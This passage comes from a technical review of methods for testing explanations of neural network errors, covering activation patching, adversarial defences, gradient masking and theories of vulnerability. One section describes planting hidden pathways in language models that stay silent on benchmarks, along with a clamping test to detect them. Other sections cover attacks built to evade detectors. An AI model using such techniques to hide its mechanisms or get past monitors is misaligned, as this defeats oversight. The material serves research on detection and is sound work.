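
A patch can also have an effect that appears only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network normally chooses a third class only when a context signal reaches 1, but after the patch, 0.75 is enough. Tests with a weak context signal would miss this, so the paper recommends testing a patch in varied contexts.

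The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the search for a direction. The penalty grows as the patched state moves away from the average of natural states with the values the patch is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this divergence from natural states without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced a measure of the divergence, from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and the paper leaves open how to tell them apart.

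### Planting hidden pathways

To tell them apart, one needs cases where the answer is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · z − b),

where z is the input to a feed-forward block after the patched layer, u is a direction and b is slightly higher than u · z on every benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. It becomes active only if a patch pushes z unusually far along u.

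The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, some without planted pathways. The interventions included full patches, average differences of varying size, and directions found by DAS. Whenever a patch gave the predicted answer, they repeated the patch with the planted units switched off. If the answer changed back, the patch had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

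Liu and Chen then asked which measurements could identify these false successes without access to the switch. On the pronoun task, the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state and a related distance based on local geometry had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. These are all below 0.5, so false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let a small, ordinary-looking change to the state flip the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. On the agreement task, the AUROCs for these two distances ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.82 across models, tasks and kinds of pathway.

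Including failed patches makes distance look much better. When Liu and Chen used the two distances to pick out, from all interventions, those in which the planted units supplied over half of the decision, the AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.84. A researcher who validated a distance measure that way could be badly misled about the successful patches, which are the ones people report.

### The clamping test

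Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each later feed-forward neuron, they record the range of its activations in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the patched run while holding every neuron within its range, and compute

score = (LD patched − LD clamped) / typical natural LD,

where LD is the logit difference in favour of the answer that the patched run gives. Negative scores count as zero. If clamping lowers the difference from 4 to 1 and natural runs typically have a difference of 3, the score is 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied as much support as an ordinary decision has in total. Divergence that the later layers ignore gets a score of zero.

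The table gives the range of AUROCs for identifying false successes across the four models and two tasks. In the last column, Liu and Chen moved the later activations to a nearby region of natural activations before clamping them.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units, normally silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
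| Extra input to one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Extra input to 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Extra input to 128 neurons, each kept in its normal range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The near-perfect scores for new units mean little, because Liu and Chen defined a false success by switching such units off, and clamping a normally silent unit to zero does almost the same thing. They describe all three kinds of pathway that push single neurons out of range as a sanity check. Pathways that keep every neuron in range are the harder test and remain an unsolved problem. Each activation is normal on its own but the combination is unusual, like a height of 190 cm with a weight of 45 kg. On the three larger models, clamping alone scored 0.39 to 0.70 for these pathways. Projecting first raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85, except on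 Qwen's pronoun task, where no method was reliably better than chance.

The results behind the averages are also quite unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of false successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the AUROC of clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

Searches by gradient descent were especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when pathways that push single neurons out of range were present during the search, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. On the agreement task, the share ranged from under 1% in one GPT-2 setting to 76% in one Qwen setting. A high success rate for an optimised direction is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate for a plain copy of activations. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, this reduced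 the share of successes that relied on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they kept the penalty and barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes used the planted pathways.

### How common false successes are

Liu and Chen ran the same test on unaltered models, counting successes that scored above 1. These made up at most 0.8% of successes in every model and task for full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS. They also ran DAS in Pythia-6.9B while excluding the ordinary DAS direction and the direction along which activations vary most. It still succeeded on about a quarter to a third of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a signal can be spread over many directions, so finding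 it outside the most obvious ones need not indicate a hidden pathway.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1. All of these successes came from patches at the last token, where full patches produced no such cases. The responsible neurons are also active on natural inputs, but the patch drove them beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unaltered model has no switch that could confirm them.

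The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only one kind of hidden pathway, the kind that pushes single neurons outside their range. In the altered models, a score above 1 caught 80 to 94% of false successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed inside it. The test also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway through attention or through another word.

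### Mixtures of clean and attacked activations

All these experiments patched between different sentences, not between clean and perturbed versions of one input, but the geometric argument applies to both. When Coppola and Lee copied three of 16 channels from an attacked run into a clean one, they created a mixed state that neither the clean nor the attacked image produces. A corrupting patch can therefore cause an error in a way that the attack does not. This is no reason to reject the method, since every partial patch creates such a mixture.

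Suppose an attack changes three channels, a, b and c, from 0 to 1, and the margin is 2 − 3 · ReLU(a − b) − 3c:

| State | a, b, c | ReLU(a − b) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attacked run | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a corrupted | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a and b corrupted | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| a restored | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| c restored | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |

The attack does all its harm through c, but ordinary two-way patching would suggest that a is one of several shifts that are each enough to cause the error. Corrupting a alone does exactly as much harm as the attack, and restoring it has no effect. The harm from corrupting a comes from a later unit that is zero in both the clean and attacked runs. That unit responds to a difference between a and b that the attack never creates, so corrupting b as well removes the effect. An investigator who finds a harmful channel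 should also corrupt the channels that normally shift with it, and check whether later units stay within the range of the clean and attacked runs.

The choice of runs to define that range is less obvious for perturbed inputs than for Liu and Chen's prompts. An attacked image may already produce unusual activations, as Yun and colleagues found when they measured how fast the shift grew between stages. Activity that appears only under attack lies outside the natural range if the claim is about how the classifier recognises clean images. But if the claim is about how the attack causes errors, that activity may be the mechanism, and treating it as an artefact would then rule out the correct explanation in advance.

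Suppose a unit ranges from 0 to 1 on clean images and from 3 to 5 on attacked ones. A corrupting patch that sets the unit to 4 reproduces a value seen under attack, but 9 is outside both ranges. So a sensible reference for a corrupting patch is the set of attacked images that receive the same wrong label. For typos, the reference should include misspelled reviews from the start, because people often write them.

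Restoring patches need more care, because the rest of the patched run is still perturbed. Clamping its later neurons to the range of clean runs could remove the effects of the remaining perturbation as well as any hidden pathway. If a hidden pathway adds 2 to the margin and the remaining perturbation subtracts 2, clamping removes both effects, so the margin stays the same and the score is zero. Perturbed inputs that the classifier still labels correctly are a better reference, because their later activations also reflect a perturbation. The investigator should name the reference before running the test, because a different choice can reverse the result.

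### Compensation and interactions

Backup components can make a corrupting patch understate a channel's effect under attack. Suppose a channel contributes 3 to the margin, but a backup restores 2 when an investigator corrupts the channel alone, so the measured loss is 1. If the real attack also disables the backup, the same channel accounts for a loss of 3. The investigator can reveal the compensation by repeating the patch with the later components held at their values from the unpatched clean run, which here raises the measured loss from 1 to 3.

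Compensation also complicates the clamping test. Clamping is itself a disturbance, and Liu and Chen acknowledge that later components may react to it, which would make the score an inaccurate measure of how much of the decision depended on unusual activity.

Interactions between components are a separate problem. According to Liu and Chen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed in 2026 that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activations. For example, suppose a perturbation raises two channels from zero to a and b, and the margin is 4 − a − b − 0.5ab. If both shifts are 1, corrupting the first channel alone lowers the margin by 1, and restoring it alone raises the margin by 1.5. If both shifts are 2, corrupting it lowers the margin by 2, and restoring it raises the margin by 4. Doubling the shifts doubles the effect of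 corrupting the channel but quadruples the gap between the two effects, from 0.5 to 2. Corrupting and restoring a channel will therefore tend to give less consistent results for strong attacks than for weak ones, even if both use the same channels, and a single number for the channel's effect will be less accurate for strong attacks.

### Explanations through a stand-in network

Some researchers describe a shift in terms of features instead of neurons or directions. The features come from a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activations with a small number of active features and reconstructs the activations from them. Another such network, the transcoder, reproduces the output of a feed-forward block. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested whether these networks remain accurate when the input changes slightly.

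They searched for paraphrases that changed the 20 most active features as much as possible. Replacing a single word with a synonym lowered the overlap in GPT-2's autoencoder to 0.27 at the worst layer, or eight or nine shared features out of 20 (an overlap of 1 means identical sets). When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two shared features. GPT-2's transcoder was more stable, with overlaps of 0.70 for single-word changes and 0.38 for rephrased sentences. The autoencoder and transcoder do not account for all of the instability, because the single-word changes also altered GPT-2's own next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

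Ladner and Althoff therefore define a stricter condition. A sparse autoencoder S is δ-equivalent to the model on a set of states if

‖h − S(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every state h in the set,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest error in any coordinate. The set contains a continuous region around the representations of the paraphrases, and a verification program proves the bound for all of it, not just for sampled points. For layer 1 of GPT-2's autoencoder, they proved a typical bound below 1. But the paraphrases also changed the model's own activations by amounts of that size, so the stand-in's error could be as large as the shift that an investigator wants to explain. The errors were larger in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder with the verifier in mind reduced the proved bound by about 90% at layer 6, though only two or three of the top 20 features were then guaranteed to survive a paraphrase.

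This result concerns how accurate a description is, not what causes an error, and it covers one layer at a time. The regions are still too small to link the layers into a guarantee for the whole model. But because of this result, an investigator who patches a feature can also check that the stand-in's reconstruction error on perturbed inputs is well below the shift.

### Explanations that fit any network

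A set of successful patches may also be compatible with many different mechanisms. Researchers often test whether a network follows a simple algorithm by looking for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They swap the activations mapped to a variable between two inputs, and the map passes the test if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. DAS looks for linear maps, but the general theory allows any invertible map.

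Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with unrestricted maps, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations. The match is possible because a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and convert the result back into activations that give the required output. The map then performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

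Sutter and colleagues found maps that passed 100% of swaps on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights. They also found successful maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. Simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so a simple map that works is still some evidence about what a network has learned. But the theory gives no principled limit on how complex a map may be. Requiring linear maps avoids the theorem but may miss information that the network stores in another form. It also doesn't prevent every false match, since Makelov and colleagues found a linear direction in a block with random weights.

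Suppose someone claims that a sentiment classifier first computes whether a word is misspelled and then reduces that word's influence on the label. A trained nonlinear map could seem to confirm this even if the classifier doesn't work this way. Investigators can guard against this by fixing the form of the map in advance, testing it on reviews and typos not used to fit it, and repeating the whole search on an untrained copy of the classifier. If the search succeeds as often on the untrained copy, its success on the trained classifier is no evidence for the claim.

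## Removing the shift and attacking again

A repair changes the classifier or its input so that a particular kind of shift no longer occurs. It is a coarser experiment than a patch, but it doesn't need the clean version of each input. If that kind of shift causes the errors, accuracy on perturbed inputs should rise. An attacker who knows about the repair should also fail, unless they can bring the shift back or cause errors without it.

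Most repairs change more than the shift, so they may succeed for other reasons. A failure doesn't rule out the shift as the cause of the errors either, because the repair itself may be poor, like the adapters that lowered language models' accuracy in the layers where patching had worked best.

### Re-estimating the statistics of corrupted images

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each feature map, such a layer computes

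output = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β,

where z is an activation, μ and σ are the map's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are trained constants. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the network uses fixed values from the training set. If fog lowers every activation in a map by 3 and halves their spread, the fixed values no longer centre or scale the map correctly, and the later layers receive numbers in an unfamiliar range.

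*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed values with the mean and standard deviation computed from the corrupted images, which requires no labels or retraining. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to 50,000 photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and all 25 standard networks tested improved. With only eight images at a time, blending the new statistics with the old ones gave 48.6%.

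The repair removes the change in each map's mean and spread that images with the same corruption share. Schneider and colleagues ran a good control for this by shuffling the corruptions and severities together, so that every image was still corrupted but the images in a batch no longer had one corruption in common. Re-estimation then changed the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Re-estimating the statistics on clean photographs did not raise accuracy either, so the repair does not simply improve the network in general. In the reverse experiment, networks classified clean photographs using the statistics of corrupted ones. The error rate increased with the distance between those statistics and the clean ones, much as one would expect from a corrupting patch.

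The repair recovered a little under a third of the accuracy lost to corruption. The same kind of network labels about 76.1% of clean photographs correctly, so corruption lowered accuracy by about 37 points, and the repair restored 11.5 of them. Schneider and colleagues conclude that differences in means and variances can mostly explain the loss. Their figures don't support "mostly", although corruption also destroys detail that no repair could recover. The distance between clean and corrupted statistics predicted the error rate before the repair, and it still did after the repair had corrected the statistics, so some of the association must come from other effects of heavier corruption.

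How much re-estimation helps also depends on the network. Schneider and colleagues scored each network's errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. Re-estimation improved the score of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. It barely changed the score of a version first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 to 51.6), and it made a larger version slightly worse (45.7 to 47.3). Both of these networks still made many errors that re-estimation could not correct.

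Even when the repair works, several explanations remain possible. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found the same improvement but interpreted corruption as a change of style. The repair acts on every normalisation layer at once, so its success does not show where the harm arises. It can also change the scale of the embedding relative to the constants in the readout. Suppose the weighted sums for two classes are 1 and 0, and the constants are 0 and 0.8. The first class wins by 0.2. If a repair or corruption halves the embedding without changing its direction, the second class wins by 0.3. Rescaling only the embedding and counting the corrected labels would show how much of a repair's success comes from scale.

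### What replaced it

Re-estimating the statistics is now a baseline in a field called test-time adaptation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that adjusting the statistics worked better overall than keeping the training values. But the method needs a suitable batch. If a feature is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a batch of only dogs has a mean of 1, and subtracting it removes the evidence that they are dogs.

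According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), researchers commonly use batches of 200 images on small-image benchmarks, which is unrealistic for many deployed systems. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) adds new layers partly because batch normalisation is unstable with small batches. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) therefore includes tests with uneven classes, one image at a time, and mixed corruptions.

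Transformers usually have no batch normalisation layers to correct. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) proposes matching quantiles instead. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) adapts only γ and β in the normalisation layers and freezes the classifier. In its vision transformer, it also freezes the last normalisation layer before the readout. This makes it a cleaner experiment on representations, because any improvement must come from changes in the input to that layer.

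### Denoisers that match clean features

Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser to restore the clean logits. It reduced both the shift at the top of the network and the errors, which looked like strong evidence for their amplification claim. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.5 points. A similar denoiser, trained to match high-level features, won a 2017 defence competition against 106 other teams.

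Two of their less prominent results complicate the explanation. They trained another denoiser only to make the classifier give the right label, not to match any clean representation. It did slightly better on the most heavily attacked images, at 73.2% compared with 69.2%, and slightly worse on clean ones. It may have restored the representation anyway, but it evidently did not need to be trained to match clean features. They also put the denoiser trained for Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, whose accuracy on strongly attacked images rose from 38.4% to 71.7%, nearly as high as with a denoiser trained for the ResNet (72.9%). Two networks can represent the same image differently, so the denoiser probably changes the image in a way that helps both. Liao and colleagues suggest that it partly removes the attack and partly adds a favourable perturbation. Such a perturbation would add evidence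 for the right class, which could correct an error whatever had caused it.

All these attacks targeted classifiers without the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Pixel changes of at most 4/255, a quarter of the largest limit in Liao and colleagues' tests, reduced accuracy to 0% and could produce any label the attackers chose.

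That shows whether the denoiser protects a classifier against an informed attacker, but not what caused the original errors. The new perturbations may get past the denoiser and grow through the layers as before, in which case amplification could still be the mechanism. Or they may cause errors with only a small shift at the top of the network, in which case a large shift is unnecessary. Athalye and Carlini report accuracy and success rates, which are the same in both cases. Measuring the shift at each layer under the new attacks, as Liao and colleagues did for the old ones, would distinguish the two cases.

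Recent repairs for CLIP work on each image as it arrives. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adds a counter-perturbation meant to move an attacked image's features out of the region where the attack put them, with a strength that depends on how far the features move under some initial noise. *ATAC* (2025) measures how an image's embedding drifts under several augmentations and applies a correction when the drifts point in similar directions. Its evaluation includes two attacks with full access to the defence. One aligns the drifts so that the correction switches on, and searches for an image that the corrected system still gets wrong. This is a more demanding test than attacking CLIP alone, because the correction works only if the drift still points towards the right answer when an attacker has chosen it.

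### Attacks without the signature

An adapted attack, which is designed against a particular defence, can also test a claim about how attacks cause errors. Suppose the claim is that they push embeddings out of the regions where those of clean images lie. An attacker can search for an altered image that the classifier gets wrong even though its embedding stays within those regions. If the search succeeds with changes to the image as small as those in the original attacks, an embedding doesn't have to leave those regions for an error to occur.

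Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this for ten detectors, several of which used hidden layers. They evaded all ten by adding a penalty for being detected to the attack's objective. One detector, attached to an early block of a network for small colour photographs, had caught 99% of simple attacks. A stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector lowered the detection rate to 81%, with false alarms on 28% of clean images. An attack adapted to the detector evaded it completely. The average change to the image grew by 34%, but people still could not see it.

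Another detector estimated how densely training images surround an input's final hidden representation, assuming that attacked images end up in sparse regions. On the colour photographs, the attacked image had a *higher* density score than the original 80% of the time, even without adapting the attack. The score uses training images of whichever class the network chooses, so most attacked images scored as more typical of the wrong class than the originals did of the correct one. The assumption held up better for handwritten digits, where evading the detector nearly doubled the average change to the image, from 2.05 to 3.81, which was large enough for people to begin to notice. Low density may therefore be unnecessary for an attack in one setting and hard to avoid in another, so results should include the size of the change.

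In a third case, the signature came from the dataset. Attacked digits differed sharply from clean ones along the directions in which clean digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always black in clean images but are slightly brightened by ordinary attacks. The difference disappeared in the dataset of colour photographs, which have no such border.

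Evading a detector is only limited evidence that the detected feature doesn't cause errors. A detector measures a feature imperfectly, so an attack might evade it and still have the feature. The investigator should therefore measure the feature itself in the successful attacks. An adapted attack may also cause errors by a new route, even if the original attack worked through the feature. A restoring patch tests whether the feature was necessary for particular errors, whereas an adapted attack tests whether small changes can cause errors without it.

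### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack was good at finding errors. Most attacks follow the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making errors any harder to cause, which is called gradient masking.

Suppose the input is a single number with a clean value of 0.4. The embedding is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs above it, and the classifier errs when the embedding is 1. Adding 0.11 to the input shifts the embedding and causes an error. But the gradient at 0.4 is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient doesn't change the input. An investigator who uses this attack will find no shift and no errors, and may wrongly conclude that the defence prevents errors by preventing the shift. Gradient masking can therefore produce false evidence about the mechanism as well as a false accuracy figure.

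The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three sources of the problem: steps that make the gradient wrong or nonexistent, as in this example; randomness, which makes it vary from run to run; and long chains of computation, which make it vanish or explode. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference, found that seven relied on such effects, and developed ways around each kind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences, although the people who proposed them had already tried adapted attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated.

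AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, is still the standard automatic test, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it for evaluation. AutoAttack makes results comparable, but a new kind of defence that scores well against it still needs further testing.

Some checks can reveal masking. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace the whole image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on networks that read ballots, one iterative attack with no effective limit left accuracy at 16%, a clear sign that the search had failed. Passing such checks doesn't rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat five common signs of masking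 as a conclusive test, although some cases of masking don't fit them.

The evaluation code may also be at fault. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) reports that he changed one line of that code for a defence published at a leading security conference, and the defence's accuracy fell to 0%.

### Reading the two results together

The repair and the adapted attack test different things, so several combinations of results are possible. "Accuracy restored" refers to accuracy on the perturbed inputs that the unrepaired classifier got wrong.

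| Accuracy restored? | Adapted attack | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fails, and the search passes checks for masking | The shift probably contributed to the errors, and small changes may not cause errors without it |
| Yes | Succeeds without the shift | The shift may have caused the original errors, but errors do not require it |
| Yes | Succeeds by bringing the shift back | The repair is incomplete, and the claim about the shift survives |
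| No, although the shift is gone | Succeeds without the shift | The shift was probably a side effect |
| No, although the shift is gone | Fails | Suspect masking, since old attacked images still cause errors that a new search cannot find |

Each "yes" still depends on controls for the repair's other effects, such as a change in scale or added evidence for the right class. Each "no" is reliable only if the repair has not damaged the classifier, which we can check by measuring accuracy on clean inputs. Ordinary corruption involves no attacker, so the first column may be all that matters in practice. For example, Schneider and colleagues' repair is useful against fog even if someone could design an image to defeat it.

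### Combining the predictions of intermediate layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence based on a claim about where in the network attacks act. They trained a linear probe on each layer of a ResNet-152 to get a prediction from every layer, then attacked the final output with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The attacks hardly reduced the probes' accuracy except at the last few layers, which were also the only ones where the probability of the wrong target class rose. When they attacked a probe at an early, middle or late layer instead, the damage stayed mostly in that part of the network. They concluded that an image of a dog altered to look like a car still has mostly dog-like features in the intermediate layers.

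If so, the intermediate layers' predictions could override those of the last layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the predictions with a method they call CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and then takes the third-highest resulting score for each class. One badly fooled layer therefore cannot determine the label. They also gave the network four versions of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small random movements.

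Without training on attacked images, the system's best version reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with a previous best of 73.7%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reached about 48%, compared with a previous best of 42.7%. Attacks on the system also tended to produce pictures that resembled the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of genuine robustness.

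Their own comparisons gave some reason to doubt that the intermediate layers were responsible. On CIFAR-10, the network with several resolutions scored 41.4%, and adding the intermediate layers raised this to 53.1%. But applying CrossMax to three snapshots from the end of one training run, with no intermediate layers, raised it to 68.0%. These figures come from only 128 images, but a gap of 15 points is still large. Such snapshots are nearly the same network and probably share most of their weaknesses, so it would be surprising if they corrected one another that well. A simpler explanation is that CrossMax makes the gradient hard to follow, because the predictor that supplies the third-highest or middle score can change at each step of the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this effect as an advantage, but they thought gradient masking was unlikely after comparing variants of the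 method.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attributed the high scores to masking and designed an adapted attack, which seemed to reduce accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a mistake in their code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and in each round the code limited the change to 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of from the original. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, enough to hide the picture in noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, which they could have caught by comparing the final image with the original.

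With the limit enforced, Zhang and colleagues' corrected attack lowers accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort's attack on a stronger version of the defence, with all 54 layers, left accuracy at just over 20% on CIFAR-100, a figure he calls preliminary. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler demonstration model. In both cases, accuracy stays above that of an undefended network, which falls to about zero, but is far below what was originally claimed and below the 42.7% that training on attacked images had already achieved. No later evaluation seems to have settled how robust the strongest version is.

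The probe results remain valid for attacks aimed at one layer. Such attacks are not designed to disturb the other probes, each of which depends on its own directions. The adapted attack shows that small changes can also defeat the combined vote, which under the third-highest rule requires raising the wrong class in several layers together. An attack therefore need not make the last layers disagree with the rest. Running the probes on the adapted images would show how much of the disagreement disappears.

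Fort also questions whether all these successful attacks cause errors. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people, like the classifier, saw a road where the original showed a house, and mountains where it showed the sea. If people's answers change too, the alteration has changed the correct label and is not a perturbation in the usual sense. Two images and a short list of classes are thin evidence that this happens often. Asking people to label a random sample of the successful attacks, mixed with clean images and without hints about the target class, would give a corrected accuracy figure.

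## Testing explanations of why networks are vulnerable at all

Patching and repair can help identify the shift that caused a classifier's errors, but they don't explain why a change too small for people to notice can produce such a shift. Researchers test possible explanations by changing the training data, the training procedure or the architecture, and checking whether this makes networks easier or harder to fool. The main candidates are fragile patterns in the data, quirks of individual networks, the errors networks ordinarily make on noisy inputs, and the crowding of many features into few dimensions. Several of these explanations can be true at once. Most of the experiments show that a candidate can make networks vulnerable but don't measure how much of the vulnerability it accounts for.

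### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers learn patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change to the input. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f of the input x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every input, within a permitted limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible.

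Suppose each image contains a bold stripe with a brightness of 1 or −1, which matches the label 90% of the time, and a faint stripe with a brightness of 0.01 or −0.01, which always matches it. If y is the label (1 or −1) and f(x) is a stripe's brightness, multiplied by 100 for the faint stripe, the average of y · f(x) is 0.8 for the bold stripe and 1 for the faint one. An attacker who can change brightness by 0.05 lowers these averages to 0.75 and −4. Training for accuracy alone favours the faint stripe, so an attacker can then reverse the classifier's prediction on every image.

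Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove such fragile features from a real dataset. They took a network trained on attacked images and, for each training image, adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the two had nearly the same embedding in that network. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the classifier was accurate on clean images but had almost no resistance to attack. Changing the data alone therefore made ordinary training produce a more robust classifier. But the new images were made using a robust network's embedding, so they may also reflect other properties that made that network robust.

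Their second experiment trained classifiers on images that appear to have the wrong labels. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, and then used that class as its label. In one version they chose the class at random. In the other, each class had a fixed substitute, so that all the dogs might become "cats". These are the resulting classifiers' accuracies on clean test images with their correct labels:

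| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed substitutes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A classifier that had learned only the visible content of the images with fixed substitute labels would label clean dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the small alterations, which evidently contain patterns that also predict the labels of unaltered images.

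The version with random classes is weaker evidence. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on it using only ten features that are provably robust to small changes. It labelled 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the alterations had also added weak robust features. Goh compares this with an accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure. If the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3% is used instead, robust features account for at least a quarter of the gain over chance. The same test on the version with fixed substitutes gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so Goh considers that result sound.

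In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace suggested that the experiment could instead be read as a form of distillation, in which the new classifier recovers the old one from its mistakes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't just be copying weights. If it acquires the old network's features instead, those features must be useful, or it would do badly on clean images. This answers the objection well, but the experiment doesn't show how many of an ordinary classifier's errors arise this way.

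Later work suggests that these features are useful in a narrower sense than the bold stripe. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that they were of little use for methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and described them as shortcuts specific to one way of learning. When they trained encoders without labels on robust features, AutoAttack still fooled most of the resulting classifiers, so removing fragile features from the data may not be enough to make a classifier robust.

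### Attacks that exploit one network's quirks

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks that fool one network but not others trained for the same task. At each step, he changed the image to make the target network more likely to choose the wrong class and ten other networks more likely to choose the correct one. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, this attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled the target 99.6% of the time and the new network 52.1% of the time.

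Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed substitute labels. Classifiers trained on PGD images reached 23.7% accuracy on clean images with correct labels, but those trained on images from his own attacks reached only 2.5%. The latter gave the substitute label 75.9% of the time, so they had learned the visible content under the wrong names. He concludes that his attacks contain no features from which another network can learn the correct labels.

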